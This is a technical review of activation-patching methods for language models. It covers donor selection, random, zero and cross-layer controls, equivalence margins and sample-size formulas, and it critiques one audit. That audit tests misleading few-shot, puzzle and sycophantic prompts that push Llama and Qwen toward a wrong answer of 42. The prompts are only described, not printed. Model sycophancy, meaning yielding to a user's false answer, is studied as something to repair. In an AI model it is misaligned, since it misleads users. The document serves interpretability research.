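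For this score, the donor's answer should differ from both the correct answer and the original wrong one, so that the categories don't overlap. The experimenter should also take the donor's answer from the model's actual output on the donor run, since the model can get the donor problem wrong.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) took neuron activations from problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format, such as Python code, and patched them into versions of the same problems that it failed in another format, such as word problems. This corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction. They also tested donors with different numbers and randomly chosen neurons, which control for the source of the activations and the place they are patched. The same-answer donors described earlier would help in these experiments.

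But the patched neurons were at the final token in layers 16 and above, where the answer becomes readable, and a donor with different numbers usually has a different answer too. If the failed problem is 17 + 25, a donor from 20 + 22 would share the answer, 42, but not the numbers. If that donor worked as well as the matching one, the patch might have transferred little more than the finished answer.

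A patch can also raise the donor answer's score by carrying over broad context from the donor prompt. This seems to have happened in one test from *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, which moved the state of selected heads from a problem about adding times to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.21, compared with 1.34 when the donor performed the same operation as the receiving problem, so changing the operation added nothing.

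### Donors that differ in one variable

An unrelated problem differs from the failing one in many ways, so if patching in its state doesn't work, the experimenter can't tell which difference mattered. *Represented Is Not Computed* avoids this by using donor problems that differ in only one of three quantities. Its small transformers take a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, and output the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$. For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=0$, the answer is 15.

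The study patched what the output positions read from the token that specifies $D$, at every layer. It patched runs that were already correct, and every donor had a different answer.

| Donor differs only in | Keeps its own answer | Gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The route therefore carried $D$ to the output, but no information about $N$ or $B$ that affected the answer. A simple linear readout could still recover $N/B^D$, which depends on all three quantities, from states at that same token with an $R^2$ of 0.96, so a state can contain information that the rest of the network does not use.

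An ordinary donor from another problem would have hidden this pattern. If $N$, $B$ and $D$ all differed, the patched model should output the digit at the donor's position in its own number, written in its own base. That digit often matches neither the model's original answer nor the donor's, so a script that checked only those two answers would record an unexplained failure.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to choosing donors. A patched run may relay the donor's answer, or it may combine the transplanted value with its own prompt. Suppose the receiving problem is 3 + 4 and the patch is meant to transfer only the first number. If the donor is 5 + 4, relaying and combining both give 9. If the donor is 5 + 9, relaying gives 14, while combining still gives 9.

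When the study used uninformative donors, the patched output matched the donor's in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run, which fits both explanations. With donors that could distinguish the explanations, the main models copied the donor in 12 of 1,994 cases and gave the recombined answer in 1,969. To learn what a patch carries, an experimenter should therefore choose donors for which the explanations predict different answers.

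### The controls side by side

Outperforming a control is informative only if the control did not fail for some other reason, such as damaging the model or carrying over the answer to another problem.

| Source | What it keeps from the clean state | What it removes | What a clean win excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector, same length | Length | Direction and content | Any vector of that length would do |
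| Zeros | Nothing | Length, direction and content | Removing the failing state is enough |
| Same problem, another layer | Problem and correct run | Match with the patched depth | A clean state from the tested layer would do |
| Another problem, same layer | Depth and features common to clean runs | This problem's content and answer | Any solved problem's state would do |
| One reusable clean state | Depth and features common to clean runs | This problem's content; variation between cases | That one fixed vector explains all the repairs |
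| Same rule, different tokens | The rule | The particular tokens and answer | The rule alone is enough |
| Same answer, different computation | The answer | The way the model reached it | The answer alone is enough |
| Another wrong run, same prompt | Prompt and depth | Features specific to correct runs | Any realistic change of state would do |
| Clean state at random components | Clean-run content | The selected place | Equally many random components would do |

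## Choosing a margin and a sample size

Some failing problems recover under almost any patch and others under none. If an experimenter tested the clean source on one set of problems and the random source on another, either source could repair more problems just because its set was easier. Patching both sources into the same problems rules this out. It also measures the difference between the sources more precisely when they tend to repair the same problems.

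### Comparing two sources case by case

Suppose an experimenter tries both sources on 100 failing cases:

| | Random source repairs | Random source fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean source repairs | 30 | 15 |
| Clean source fails | 10 | 45 |

Clean recovery is 45% and random recovery is 40%. With $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ again counting the cases that only the clean or only the random source repairs, the contrast and its standard error are

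$$D = \frac{n_{10}-n_{01}}{n} = \frac{15-10}{100} = 0.05, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n_{10}+n_{01}}{n} - D^2\right)} \approx 0.050$$

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 5 points, or about −5 to +15.

Tai gets such intervals from a paired bootstrap. A program draws 100 problems at random, with replacement, from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each problem's clean and random outcomes together and computes the contrast. After 5,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For samples of this size, the formula and the bootstrap give nearly the same interval.

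The interval narrows as the sources agree on more cases, even if the recovery rates stay at 45% and 40%:

| Both repair | Only clean | Only random | Neither | 95% interval for the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27 | 22 | 33 | −8.7 to +18.7 |
| 30 | 15 | 10 | 45 | −4.8 to +14.8 |
| 38 | 7 | 2 | 53 | −0.8 to +10.8 |

In the top row the outcomes are independent, so pairing has no advantage over two separate samples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of language models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's accuracy. At 45% accuracy this is 0.2475, which matches the middle row. On a 164-question coding test, pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from about 11 percentage points to about 8.

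The width of a published interval gives a rough count of the disagreements. For Qwen with the puzzle hijack, Tai reports a contrast of −2 points with an interval of −15 to +11 on 100 cases. That width implies that the clean and random sources disagreed on about 44 cases, compared with about 48 if their outcomes were independent. Roughly 21 of those problems were repaired only by the clean source and 23 only by the random one, so the two sources repaired largely different sets of problems despite their similar totals. For Llama with the few-shot hijack, the interval implies about 29 disagreements, compared with 49 for independent outcomes.

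### No significant difference is not a small difference

An interval that includes zero means that the data do not show which source is better. To show that the clean source's advantage is smaller than the practical margin, the whole interval has to lie below the margin. With a margin of 25 points, all four combinations can occur:

| Interval for the contrast | Clean source shown to be better | Advantage shown to be below 25 points |
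|---|---|---|
| −5 to +15 | no | yes |
| −18 to +27 | no | no |
| +5 to +20 | yes | yes |
| +8 to +28 | yes | no |

The second row gives Tai's rounded result for Qwen with the few-shot hijack, which comes from only 22 cases. Given this result, the clean state could be no better than random vectors, or it could beat them by more than the margin. Tai therefore calls the result exploratory.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the sources differ by at least the margin $\delta$, and the data must refute this:

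$$H_0: |D| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |D| < \delta$$

The standard procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against $D \le -\delta$ and one against $D \ge \delta$, and declare equivalence if both reject. Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

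A comparison of two methods of training an image model shows the effect of too little data. The methods' average scores differed by 0.006, which was within the margin of 0.01. But with only two training runs per method, the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043, well beyond the margin. The experiment had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required about 12 runs of each.

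Tai's "identity-light" label is a one-sided version of this test, because it requires only that the upper limit be 25 points or less. A site where random vectors far outperform clean states would also qualify. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and passing one rarely supports a claim of equivalence, according to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

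Under Tai's labelling rules, a larger sample can strengthen the evidence that clean states do better, yet change the label to identity-light, which suggests that the source hardly matters. This can happen because identity-light takes priority over "moderate positive advantage", which requires an interval that lies above zero and contains the margin. Llama with the few-shot hijack has a contrast of +18 points with an interval of +8 to +28, so it gets the moderate label. With about 205 cases and the same contrast and rate of disagreement, the interval would shrink to about +11 to +25 and the label would change to identity-light. Reporting the two columns of the table above separately avoids this problem.

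### Why the margin comes first

Choosing a margin after seeing the interval makes the test meaningless, because any finite interval passes for some margin. An experimenter who sees an upper limit of +12, for example, can pass by choosing a margin of 15. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages setting or changing margins afterwards, because it is hard to show that the data did not influence the choice. It also rejects picking an arbitrary margin so that a trial of feasible size can meet it.

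Experimenters can still report the smallest margin that their data would have passed, provided they describe it accurately. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for language models' reports about their own computation, and *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) gives the figure alongside a verdict based on a margin of ±0.02 fixed in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds because they rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are negligible. It treats one result as inconclusive because the bound, 0.427 standard deviations, was so wide.

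Some studies derive the margin from noise. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) measured how much a model's answers varied between repeated runs and set the margin at about three times the width of that noise interval. Kousar and Zia chose their 0.10-point margin for image models after a pilot with one random permutation and before the main runs with ten. Valid permutations of the same block typically differed by about 0.05 points (one standard deviation), so a smaller effect would be hard to distinguish from random variation between permutations.

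A margin based on noise reflects the differences an experiment can detect, which may not be the differences that matter in practice. Knopov and Shvai prefer to set the margin at the smallest difference that would change a decision. For a source contrast, the decision might be whether to keep looking for problem-specific content at a site.

### How large is 25 points?

Tai fixed the 25-point margin before the audit but doesn't justify that number. In Llama's puzzle audit, clean recovery was 45%. If random vectors had repaired 21%, the clean source's advantage would have been 24 points, or 53% of clean recovery. With enough cases, the site would still have been labelled identity-light.

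Drug regulators judge a margin against the size of the older drug's effect. In the FDA's example, an older drug for heart attacks lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. A new drug had to preserve at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. The FDA also insists that a margin never exceed the older drug's whole effect.

The same rule applies to patching if clean recovery is treated as the whole effect. For 45 repairs in 100 cases, the lower 95% limit is about 36%, and half of that gives a margin of 18 points. Tai's interval for the clean-minus-random contrast ends at +12.0, so the result passes this stricter test. Qwen's puzzle result on GSM8K also passes, with an upper limit of +11 against a margin of about 15. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the clean source repaired 14 of 50 cases. The lower limit there is about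 17%, so a 25-point margin is larger than the lower limit of the whole effect, when it should be only a fraction of it. The contrast's upper limit of +20 is below 25 but well above the 9 points that the half-effect rule would allow.

An experimenter can also build the fraction into the score. To test whether the random source keeps at least half of the clean recovery, the score for each case is

$$s_j = r_j(\text{rand}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_j(\text{clean})$$

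and the test succeeds if the lower limit of the average is above zero. In the first table of this section, the average is 0.40 − 0.225 = 0.175, with an interval of about 0.09 to 0.26, so the random source passes.

Tai's own sensitivity table shows how the verdict on Llama's puzzle site changes with the margin. The data are the same in every row:

| Margin (points) | Upper limit, clean minus random | Upper limit, clean minus zero | Tai's label |
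|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +12, above margin | +25, above margin | unresolved |
| 15 | below margin | +25, above margin | identity-light |
| 20 | below margin | +25, above margin | identity-light |
| 25 | below margin | equals margin | magnitude-sensitive |
| 30 | below margin | below margin | loose source-invariance |

The last two labels do not appear in Tai's formal definition. Under that definition, the identity label changes only once, when the margin reaches 12 points, and the magnitude label stays "moderate" throughout. At a margin of 30 points, a result could be labeled "source-invariance" even if two thirds of the clean recovery depended on the source.

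### How many cases are enough?

The number of cases depends on how far the true contrast lies from the margin. Tai's Theorem 1 calls this distance $\Delta$ and asks for a rule that can tell a contrast of at most $\delta-\Delta$ from one of at least $\delta+\Delta$, with an error probability no greater than $\alpha$. A sufficient number of cases is

$$n = \frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\Delta^2}$$

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values can stray from its expectation. Each case contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the contrast, so

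$$P\big(|\hat D - D| > \Delta\big) \le 2e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

and setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ gives $n$. Halving the distance to the margin quadruples the number of cases.

At $\alpha = 0.15$, the numerator is 5.18. Llama's puzzle contrast of about 3 points is 22 points from the margin, and its few-shot contrast of 18 points is 7 points away. The formula gives about 107 cases for the puzzle audit and 1,057 for the few-shot audit. Tai used 100 for each, which is slightly too few for the puzzle audit and less than a tenth of the required number for the few-shot audit. However, the caption to Tai's plot of the formula describes the puzzle audit as "well above the upper-bound curve" and the few-shot audit as near it.

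With 100 cases, the theorem covers only contrasts at least 22.8 points from the 25-point margin, which means those below 2.2 or above 47.8. A site with 45% clean recovery cannot reach 47.8, so the theorem cannot guarantee that a large advantage there will be detected. The required numbers of cases also rise to about 152 and 1,506 if the 15% error budget is split equally among the three contrasts, as in Tai's audit.

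Theorem 1 also gives a lower bound, a number of cases below which no rule can meet the error target:

$$n \ge \frac{\eta(1-\eta)\ln\big(1/(4\alpha)\big)}{4\Delta^2}$$

Here $\eta$ keeps the random source's recovery rate away from 0 and 1. With Tai's value of 0.4, the lower bound is 0.6 cases for the puzzle audit and 6.3 for the few-shot audit. The two bounds match in rate, as Tai says, because both grow as $1/\Delta^2$, but they differ by a factor of 169. The puzzle audit does not satisfy the lower bound's assumptions, because they would require a negative recovery rate.

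A standard planning formula gives a more useful number. Let $\sigma^2$ be the share of cases on which the sources disagree, minus $D^2$. For a 2.5% risk of wrongly placing the contrast below the margin and an 80% chance of correctly doing so, the experimenter needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

| Distance from the margin | Tai's lower bound | Planning formula, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ | Tai's sufficient number |
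|---|---|---|---|
| 22 points | 0.6 | 41 | 107 |
| 7 points | 6.3 | 400 | 1,057 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires more cases because it allows for sources that disagree on every case. By the planning formula, 100 cases were enough for the puzzle audit but far too few to tell whether the few-shot contrast was above or below 25 points. They were enough to show that the contrast was above zero for the random vectors used.

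These distances come from contrasts that Tai had already observed. Researchers planning a new experiment have to assume a contrast before collecting data, and assuming exactly zero is optimistic. In Knopov and Shvai's example, the number of runs required per method rises from 12 to about 42 if the true difference equals the observed one.

### What the 20% error guarantee covers

The 20% limit on wrong labels comes from Tai's Proposition 3, which adds the 5% allowed for the selection stage to the 15% for the audit. The proof only adds error probabilities, so the errors need not be independent.

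The guarantee holds only if the experimenter fixes the margin and the other thresholds before seeing any data, and if the design and audit cases don't overlap. It is unclear from Tai's published counts whether they do. The bootstrap intervals must also achieve their nominal 95% coverage, which they do only approximately in small samples. Even if all these conditions hold, a limit of one wrong label in five is loose. Tai audited four combinations of model and hijack, and adding their limits bounds the chance of at least one wrong label only at 80%.

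The label's guarantee covers only recovery rates. For a site labelled identity-light, it limits the risk that the true clean-minus-random contrast exceeds 25 points, but the contrast could still be small for a reason unrelated to what the clean state carries.

A careless experiment can produce such a result. Suppose the script that scores the answers misjudges one in ten correct answers and one in ten incorrect ones. Every contrast then shrinks by a fifth, so a true advantage of 30 points appears as 24. More cases would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The EMA warns that poor sensitivity in drug trials likewise makes treatments look alike, which raises the risk of a false claim of equivalence. A trial can guard against this by including a placebo as well as the two drugs. In Tai's puzzle audits on GSM8K, the zero source partly serves as the placebo. Clean states clearly outperformed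 it in both models, so the experiments could detect a difference of that size.

### Random seeds as a second source of variation

A bootstrap over problems treats the random vectors as fixed, so its interval describes how the result might change with new problems but not with new vectors. Tai used three random seeds for Llama's puzzle audit and for Qwen's few-shot audit, but only one for each of the other two audits.

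Ignoring the seeds can make an interval much too narrow. Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons of training methods whose results varied strongly between training runs. Nominal 95% intervals computed by resampling only the test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time, and adding runs did not help. Resampling both runs and items raised coverage to about 84% with two runs per method and to 94% or 95% with five to eight. Tai resamples the seeds where there are several, but a bootstrap over three seeds understates their contribution to the variance by a third.

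Kousar and Zia also got misleading results from single draws. In the first block of Swin-T, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with one random permutation but 0.32 when averaged over ten. Three blocks of their largest MambaVision model looked content-specific with one permutation but not with ten. After averaging over ten, treating the permutations as a second source of variance widened the pooled interval for the smallest model by only 4%.

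For Llama with the few-shot hijack, the one clear clean-source advantage in Tai's audits, the single seed matters. Tai warns that another seed could bring the lower limit below zero. The published interval implies a standard error of about 5.1 points from the choice of problems. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation between seeds, the lower limit reaches zero when

$$1.96\sqrt{5.1^2 + \tau^2} = 18$$

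which gives a $\tau$ of about 7.6 points. In Llama's puzzle audit, the three seeds repaired 40%, 42% and 45% of cases, a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With that much variation, the few-shot interval would widen only to about +7 to +29. Three seeds from a different hijack are thin evidence about $\tau$, but they suggest that the few-shot advantage would probably survive new random vectors.

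## A worked audit: four sources at one fixed layer

Tai's audit tests two kinds of misleading prompt in two models on GSM8K, and repeats one of these combinations on MATH-500. In each of the five comparisons, it patches clean, random, zero and cross-layer states into the same layer. Clean states clearly outperformed random vectors in only one comparison.

### The prompts and the patch

The misleading prompts all push the model towards the same wrong answer, 42. The few-shot prompt contains two worked examples that reach the right result and then replace it with 42, along with an instruction to follow the pattern. The puzzle prompt states that 42 is the answer to a simple number sequence and includes an instruction to make the same substitution in the real problem. A model that answers 42 is therefore partly following an instruction, which it no longer does once repaired.

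Each patch replaces the residual stream at the last prompt token, the state that predicts the first generated token ($K=1$). For the puzzle prompt, the patched layer is 26 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. For the few-shot prompt, it is 16 in both models. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 26 is the second-to-last of Qwen's 28 layers.

One token can change the rest of a solution. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) forced reasoning models to start their GSM8K solutions with particular words. Solutions that started with "Okay" or "Alright" ran much longer than those that started with "To" or "First". In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B towards step-by-step reasoning worked best at the first generated token. A patch at this site could therefore repair an answer just by changing how it opens.

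Tai does not say which layer supplied the cross-layer state in the 100-case audits. In smaller runs, the source layer's number was half the patched layer's, so a patch at layer 16 used layer 8 and a patch at layer 14 used layer 7. If the audits kept this rule, the source for Qwen's puzzle patch was layer 13. Tai also does not say whether each case got its own random vector.

### Recovery rates and labels

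The table gives the percentage of failing cases that each source repaired.

| Model and prompt | Cases | Clean | Random | Zero | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, puzzle | 100 | 45 | 42.3 | 31 | 50 |
| Qwen, puzzle | 100 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama, few-shot | 100 | 70 | 52 | 52 | 12 |
| Qwen, few-shot | 22 | 45.5 | 36.4 to 50 | 40.9 | 13.6 |
| Qwen, puzzle, MATH-500 | 50 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 22 |

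The random rate for Llama with the puzzle prompt is an average over three seeds, and the range for Qwen with the few-shot prompt also covers three seeds. The source contrasts, in percentage points with 95% paired intervals or their upper limits, are:

| Model and prompt | Clean minus random | Clean minus zero | Clean minus cross-layer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, puzzle | +2.7, upper limit +12 | +14, upper limit +25 | −5 | identity-light, moderate magnitude |
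| Qwen, puzzle | −2 [−15, +11] | +20 | +15 | identity-light, moderate magnitude, layer-sensitive |
| Llama, few-shot | +18 [+8, +28] | +18 | +58 | moderate positive advantage, moderate magnitude, layer-sensitive |
| Qwen, few-shot | +3 [−18, +27] | +5 [−18, +23] | +32 [+14, +50] | exploratory, layer-sensitive |
| Qwen, puzzle, MATH-500 | +4, upper limit +20 | +10 | +6 | meets the rule for identity-light |

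"Identity-light" again refers to the 25-point margin, and a magnitude label, like the layer label, requires a lower limit above zero.

For Llama on the puzzle task, random vectors repaired 94% as many cases as clean states, and zeros repaired 69% as many. Patching can therefore achieve most of the clean recovery rate without using anything from the clean run. The cross-layer state did slightly better than the clean one. In an earlier run on 60 cases, it led by 18.3 points, with an interval of 3.3 to 33.3.

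Tai attributes that lead to layer 7 being inside the band of layers where patches work, but the published band for this combination covers only layers 12 to 14. Even if layer 7 were in the band, that would only show that patching a clean state into layer 7 works, which may not predict how well layer 7's state works when moved to another layer.

**Qwen, puzzle.** Clean states had no advantage over random vectors here either. Only one layer follows the patch, so a random vector probably makes the first token close to arbitrary, yet the model went on to solve 42% of the problems. A simple extra control would be to force a random first token without patching. If that repaired as many cases, interrupting the usual opening would be enough to produce the repairs.

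In a separate comparison, having the model paraphrase the prompt before answering repaired 15 of 30 cases, while the clean patch repaired 18. Paraphrasing may have removed the misleading instruction itself, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

Clean states have a clear lead only in the few-shot Llama setting. The lead is 18 points out of 70, so random vectors still achieved about three quarters of the clean recovery rate.

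A small test with a continuous score supports the same conclusion. On eight cases, Tai measured how much each patch reduced the hijacked answer's logit lead over the correct answer at the point where the model states its answer. The average reduction was 13.8 for clean states, 7.8 for random vectors and 8.2 for zeros. When the model had to choose between the two answers, clean states switched the choice in seven cases, zeros in one and random vectors in none.

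These results don't show that the useful content was specific to the problem. Tai tested states from other problems only with the puzzle prompt, where clean states did not clearly outperform random vectors in either model's audit.

In the 22 few-shot cases on Qwen, the clean source repaired 10, the random source repaired 8, 9 and 11 across its three seeds, zeros repaired 9, and the cross-layer state repaired 3. The clean source has a clear lead only over the cross-layer state. The first two intervals in the table are too wide to show whether it did better than the random source or zeros.

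**Qwen, MATH-500.** The layer and patch length are unchanged from GSM8K. The four sources repaired 14, 12, 9 and 11 of 50 cases. The patch can therefore repair some harder problems, but a gap of only five cases between the best and worst sources is weak evidence about which source is best.

### Comparing the controls with each other

Tai labels only contrasts with the clean source. Subtracting the controls' recovery rates from one another gives three more contrasts, again in percentage points:

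| Model and prompt | Random minus zero | Cross-layer minus random | Cross-layer minus zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, puzzle | +11 | +8 | +19 |
| Qwen, puzzle | +22 | −17 | +5 |
| Llama, few-shot | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Qwen, few-shot | +2 | −29 | −27 |
| Qwen, puzzle, MATH-500 | +6 | −2 | +4 |

These contrasts have no paired intervals because the published rates don't show which problems each source repaired. The rates do limit how wide an interval could be. In Qwen with the puzzle prompt, the random and zero sources could disagree on at most 42 + 20 = 62 problems, if they never repaired the same one. The 95% interval for their 22-point difference would then be at its widest, from about +7 to +37. This interval accounts for the choice of problems but not the choice of random vectors, because the audit used only one seed in that setting.

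The random-minus-zero column changes how to interpret the magnitude labels. In Qwen with the puzzle prompt, random vectors did much better than zeros, so the vector's magnitude may matter there.

In Llama with the few-shot prompt, random vectors and zeros repaired the same number of cases, so the clean state led both by 18 points. Because the random vectors were about as long as the clean state, the magnitude label cannot be evidence that vector size mattered. If the random and zero outcomes are independent, the difference between their repair rates is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction.

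For the same model and prompt, the cross-layer source repaired 40 points fewer cases than either random vectors or zeros. If no problem recovered under both the cross-layer and the random source, the interval would still run from about −54 to −26. The 58-point lead behind the layer-sensitive label then splits into

$$58 = \underbrace{(70-52)}_{18} + \underbrace{(52-12)}_{40}$$

Only the first 18 points are a lead over noise. The other 40 arise because the cross-layer state does worse than noise, which means it prevents repairs and is not a neutral control.

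It could do this in at least two ways. The state may be so badly matched to layer 16 that it breaks the arithmetic. Or it may be realistic enough for the later layers to process the misleading prompt normally and produce 42 again, while random vectors and zeros disrupt that processing. Counting how many of the 88 unrepaired answers were 42 would help distinguish these explanations.

The other two layer-sensitive labels have the same problem, because random vectors outperformed the cross-layer state there too. But in Llama with the puzzle prompt, the cross-layer state beat zeros by 19 points and did at least as well as the clean state. So a state from another layer can hurt with one prompt and help with another in the same model.

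### How the rates changed between runs

Tai also reports smaller runs with the same sources at the same layers:

| Model and prompt | Cases | Clean | Random | Zero | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, puzzle | 30 | 40% | 37% | 33% | 63% |
| Llama, puzzle | 60 | 38% | 47% | 33% | 57% |
| Llama, few-shot | 30 | 63% | 23% | 37% | 10% |
| Qwen, few-shot, first run | 15 | 40% | 53% | 47% | 13% |
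| Qwen, few-shot, second run | 15 | 47% | 69% | 60% | 40% |

In Llama with the puzzle prompt, the clean, random and zero rates are broadly similar to those in the audit. But with the few-shot prompt, the random rate rose from 23% on 30 cases to 52% on 100, a change of about three standard errors. Picking the best layer on the early cases cannot explain this, because that would inflate the early clean rate, yet the clean rate rose from 63% to 70%.

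The cause could be a change in the code, different problems or different random vectors. If the vectors are the cause, the 18-point lead is less reliable than the small differences between seeds in the puzzle audit suggest. Running more seeds for this combination would be the most useful addition to the audit.

The two Qwen runs are harder to explain because their results differed on the same 15 problems. Zeros repaired seven problems in the first run and nine in the second, although a zero vector is always the same and greedy decoding should produce the same output each time. The cross-layer state repaired two problems in the first run and six in the second. Hardware rounding differences might explain a few cases, and a different source layer might explain the cross-layer change. Tai gives no reason for either change.

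A further check on 20 problems per model, using the puzzle prompt, counted the failing runs each source repaired and the correct runs it spoiled.

| Source | Qwen, repaired | Qwen, spoiled | Llama, repaired | Llama, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own clean state | 5% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| One fixed clean state | 5% | 15% | 40% | 0% |
| Random vector | 10% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| Zeros | 15% | 45% | 15% | 55% |

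The first row of the "spoiled" columns is zero by construction, because writing a problem's clean state back into its own clean run changes nothing. The other rows show that patching in random or zero vectors often damages the arithmetic, which limits their usefulness as controls.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that zeros also ruin the arithmetic in 55% of Llama's failing runs, independently of whether they remove the hijack. To repair 31% of cases, they would have to remove it in

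$$\frac{0.31}{1-0.55} \approx 69\%$$

of them. The same calculation for random vectors gives 65%, while clean states repaired 45%. The controls might therefore be better than clean states at stopping the hijack, but worse at leaving the model able to do the sum. The damage rates come from only 20 problems, so this is a possibility to test and not an estimate to rely on.

The Qwen results in this check conflict with the audit. Clean states repaired 1 of 20 cases, compared with 40 of 100 in the audit at the same layer. If the true rate were 40%, a result that low would occur about once in 2,000 tries. The prompt also misled Qwen on 20 of the 21 problems it could solve (95%), compared with 53% in the larger scan, so the set-up had probably changed. Tai treats the check as secondary evidence and does not explain the difference.

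### Sycophantic prompts do not localize at one token

The sycophantic prompt starts with a user's note that the answer is definitely 42 and asks the model to confirm it. Patching one token at the best layer repaired only 20% of Qwen's 30 cases and 10% of Llama's. The differences between layers were well within chance, so no layer was suitable for comparing sources.

Longer patches repaired more cases, with 16-token patches at the best layers repairing 53% in Qwen and 50% in Llama. Qwen's best layer was its last, where the inserted state alone determines the next token, so patching 16 clean states there makes the model write the first 16 tokens of the clean answer. The result shows that a correct opening often leads to a correct ending, but it doesn't show where in the network sycophancy arises.

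For Llama, Tai reports no confirmed localization at any patch length. The full results contain one partial exception. With two patched tokens, the difference between layers was 20 points (p = 0.005, or 0.025 after correction for five patch lengths). Recovery therefore probably depends on the layer, but the difference is smaller than the 30 points Tai requires.

Tai suggests that sycophancy emerges slowly and cites Wang, Li and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *When Truth Is Overridden*, describes two stages, but both occur while the model computes a single answer letter, at different layers. In Llama3.1-8B, the preference for the user's answer appears around layer 19, and a larger change in the output probabilities peaks a few layers later. These results don't show that sycophancy takes many generated tokens to develop.

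When the answer is a single letter, patching one layer can work very well. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions with three other models' arguments for a wrong answer. Patching in a clean state at any layer from 18 upward restored 96.8% of the probability that the correct letter had lost. Wang and colleagues cut sycophancy in a similar model by 36% with a patch at the last layer.

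In both studies, the model produces the answer letter directly from the patched position, so a late clean state can nearly determine the answer. Neither result shows that another source would have failed. In Tai's experiments, the model writes a long worked solution between the patch and the final number, and every token of that solution can attend to the user's note again.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests that some of its patches may have failed because the model attended to the sycophantic text again. In Gemma 2 2B, the model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time without a patch, 65% with one layer patched and 86% with all layers patched. Renewed attention does not fully explain Tai's result, because the model can also still read the few-shot and puzzle prompts, yet one patched token often overcame them. A simple next step would be to compare the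 first words of the clean and sycophantic answers, because changing the first token cannot help if they are usually the same.

### What each result supports

The following wording stays within the data:

| Model and prompt | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| Llama, puzzle | Clean states and random vectors repaired similar shares of cases at layer 14. A clean-source advantage above 12 points is unlikely. |
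| Qwen, puzzle | Clean states had no detected advantage over one seed's random vectors at layer 26. Zeros repaired about half as many cases. |
| Llama, few-shot | Clean states repaired 18 points more cases than zeros or one seed's random vectors at layer 16. Whether they needed to come from the same problem is unknown. |
| Qwen, few-shot | The sample is too small to compare clean states with random vectors or zeros. Clean states did better than the cross-layer state tested. |
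| Qwen, puzzle, MATH-500 | The patch repaired some harder problems. The clean source's advantage over random vectors was probably below 20 points, which still allows most of its 28% recovery to depend on clean content. |

Tai's own wording is sometimes stronger. Parts of the paper call Llama with the few-shot prompt a "content mediator", based on the 40-point lead in the 30-case run. The abstract, which reflects the larger audit, calls it a candidate that still needs more seeds.

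All the claims concern two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The main experiments used 4-bit weights, and the 16-bit rerun of the layer sweep used only clean patches, so it doesn't show whether the source contrasts hold at higher precision. Two of the four GSM8K comparisons used one random seed.

The prompts are a narrow sample. Each hijack has one fixed wording and always promotes 42, so 100 cases are 100 arithmetic problems inside the same misleading text. An interval over those problems doesn't indicate how the sources would compare if the riddle or the wrong answer were different. The work also has a single author, and the unexplained differences between runs are a good reason for another group to repeat it.

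## What a missing clean-source advantage shows about where a computation lives

In Tai's puzzle audit of Llama, clean states repaired 45% of the failing cases at layer 14 and random vectors repaired 42.3%. Since random vectors did almost as well, the 45% recovery rate is not evidence that the content of the clean states repaired the answers. That content may still have repaired some individual cases.

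Overwriting this state does change the model's behaviour, since 45 of 100 wrong answers became right. The tie also hints that the site may lie on the route by which the riddle affects the answer, though not that the arithmetic happens there. If noise is enough to repair an answer, the state it replaced was probably helping to produce the wrong one. An experimenter could test this by patching random vectors into every layer. If they repaired 42% of cases at layer 14 but 10% at layer 6, the effect would depend on the site. A repair rate of about 42% at every layer would suggest that the answers were just easy to disturb.

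### Why the computation may still be there

A tie does not show that the arithmetic happens elsewhere, because a site can matter without giving the clean source a visible lead.

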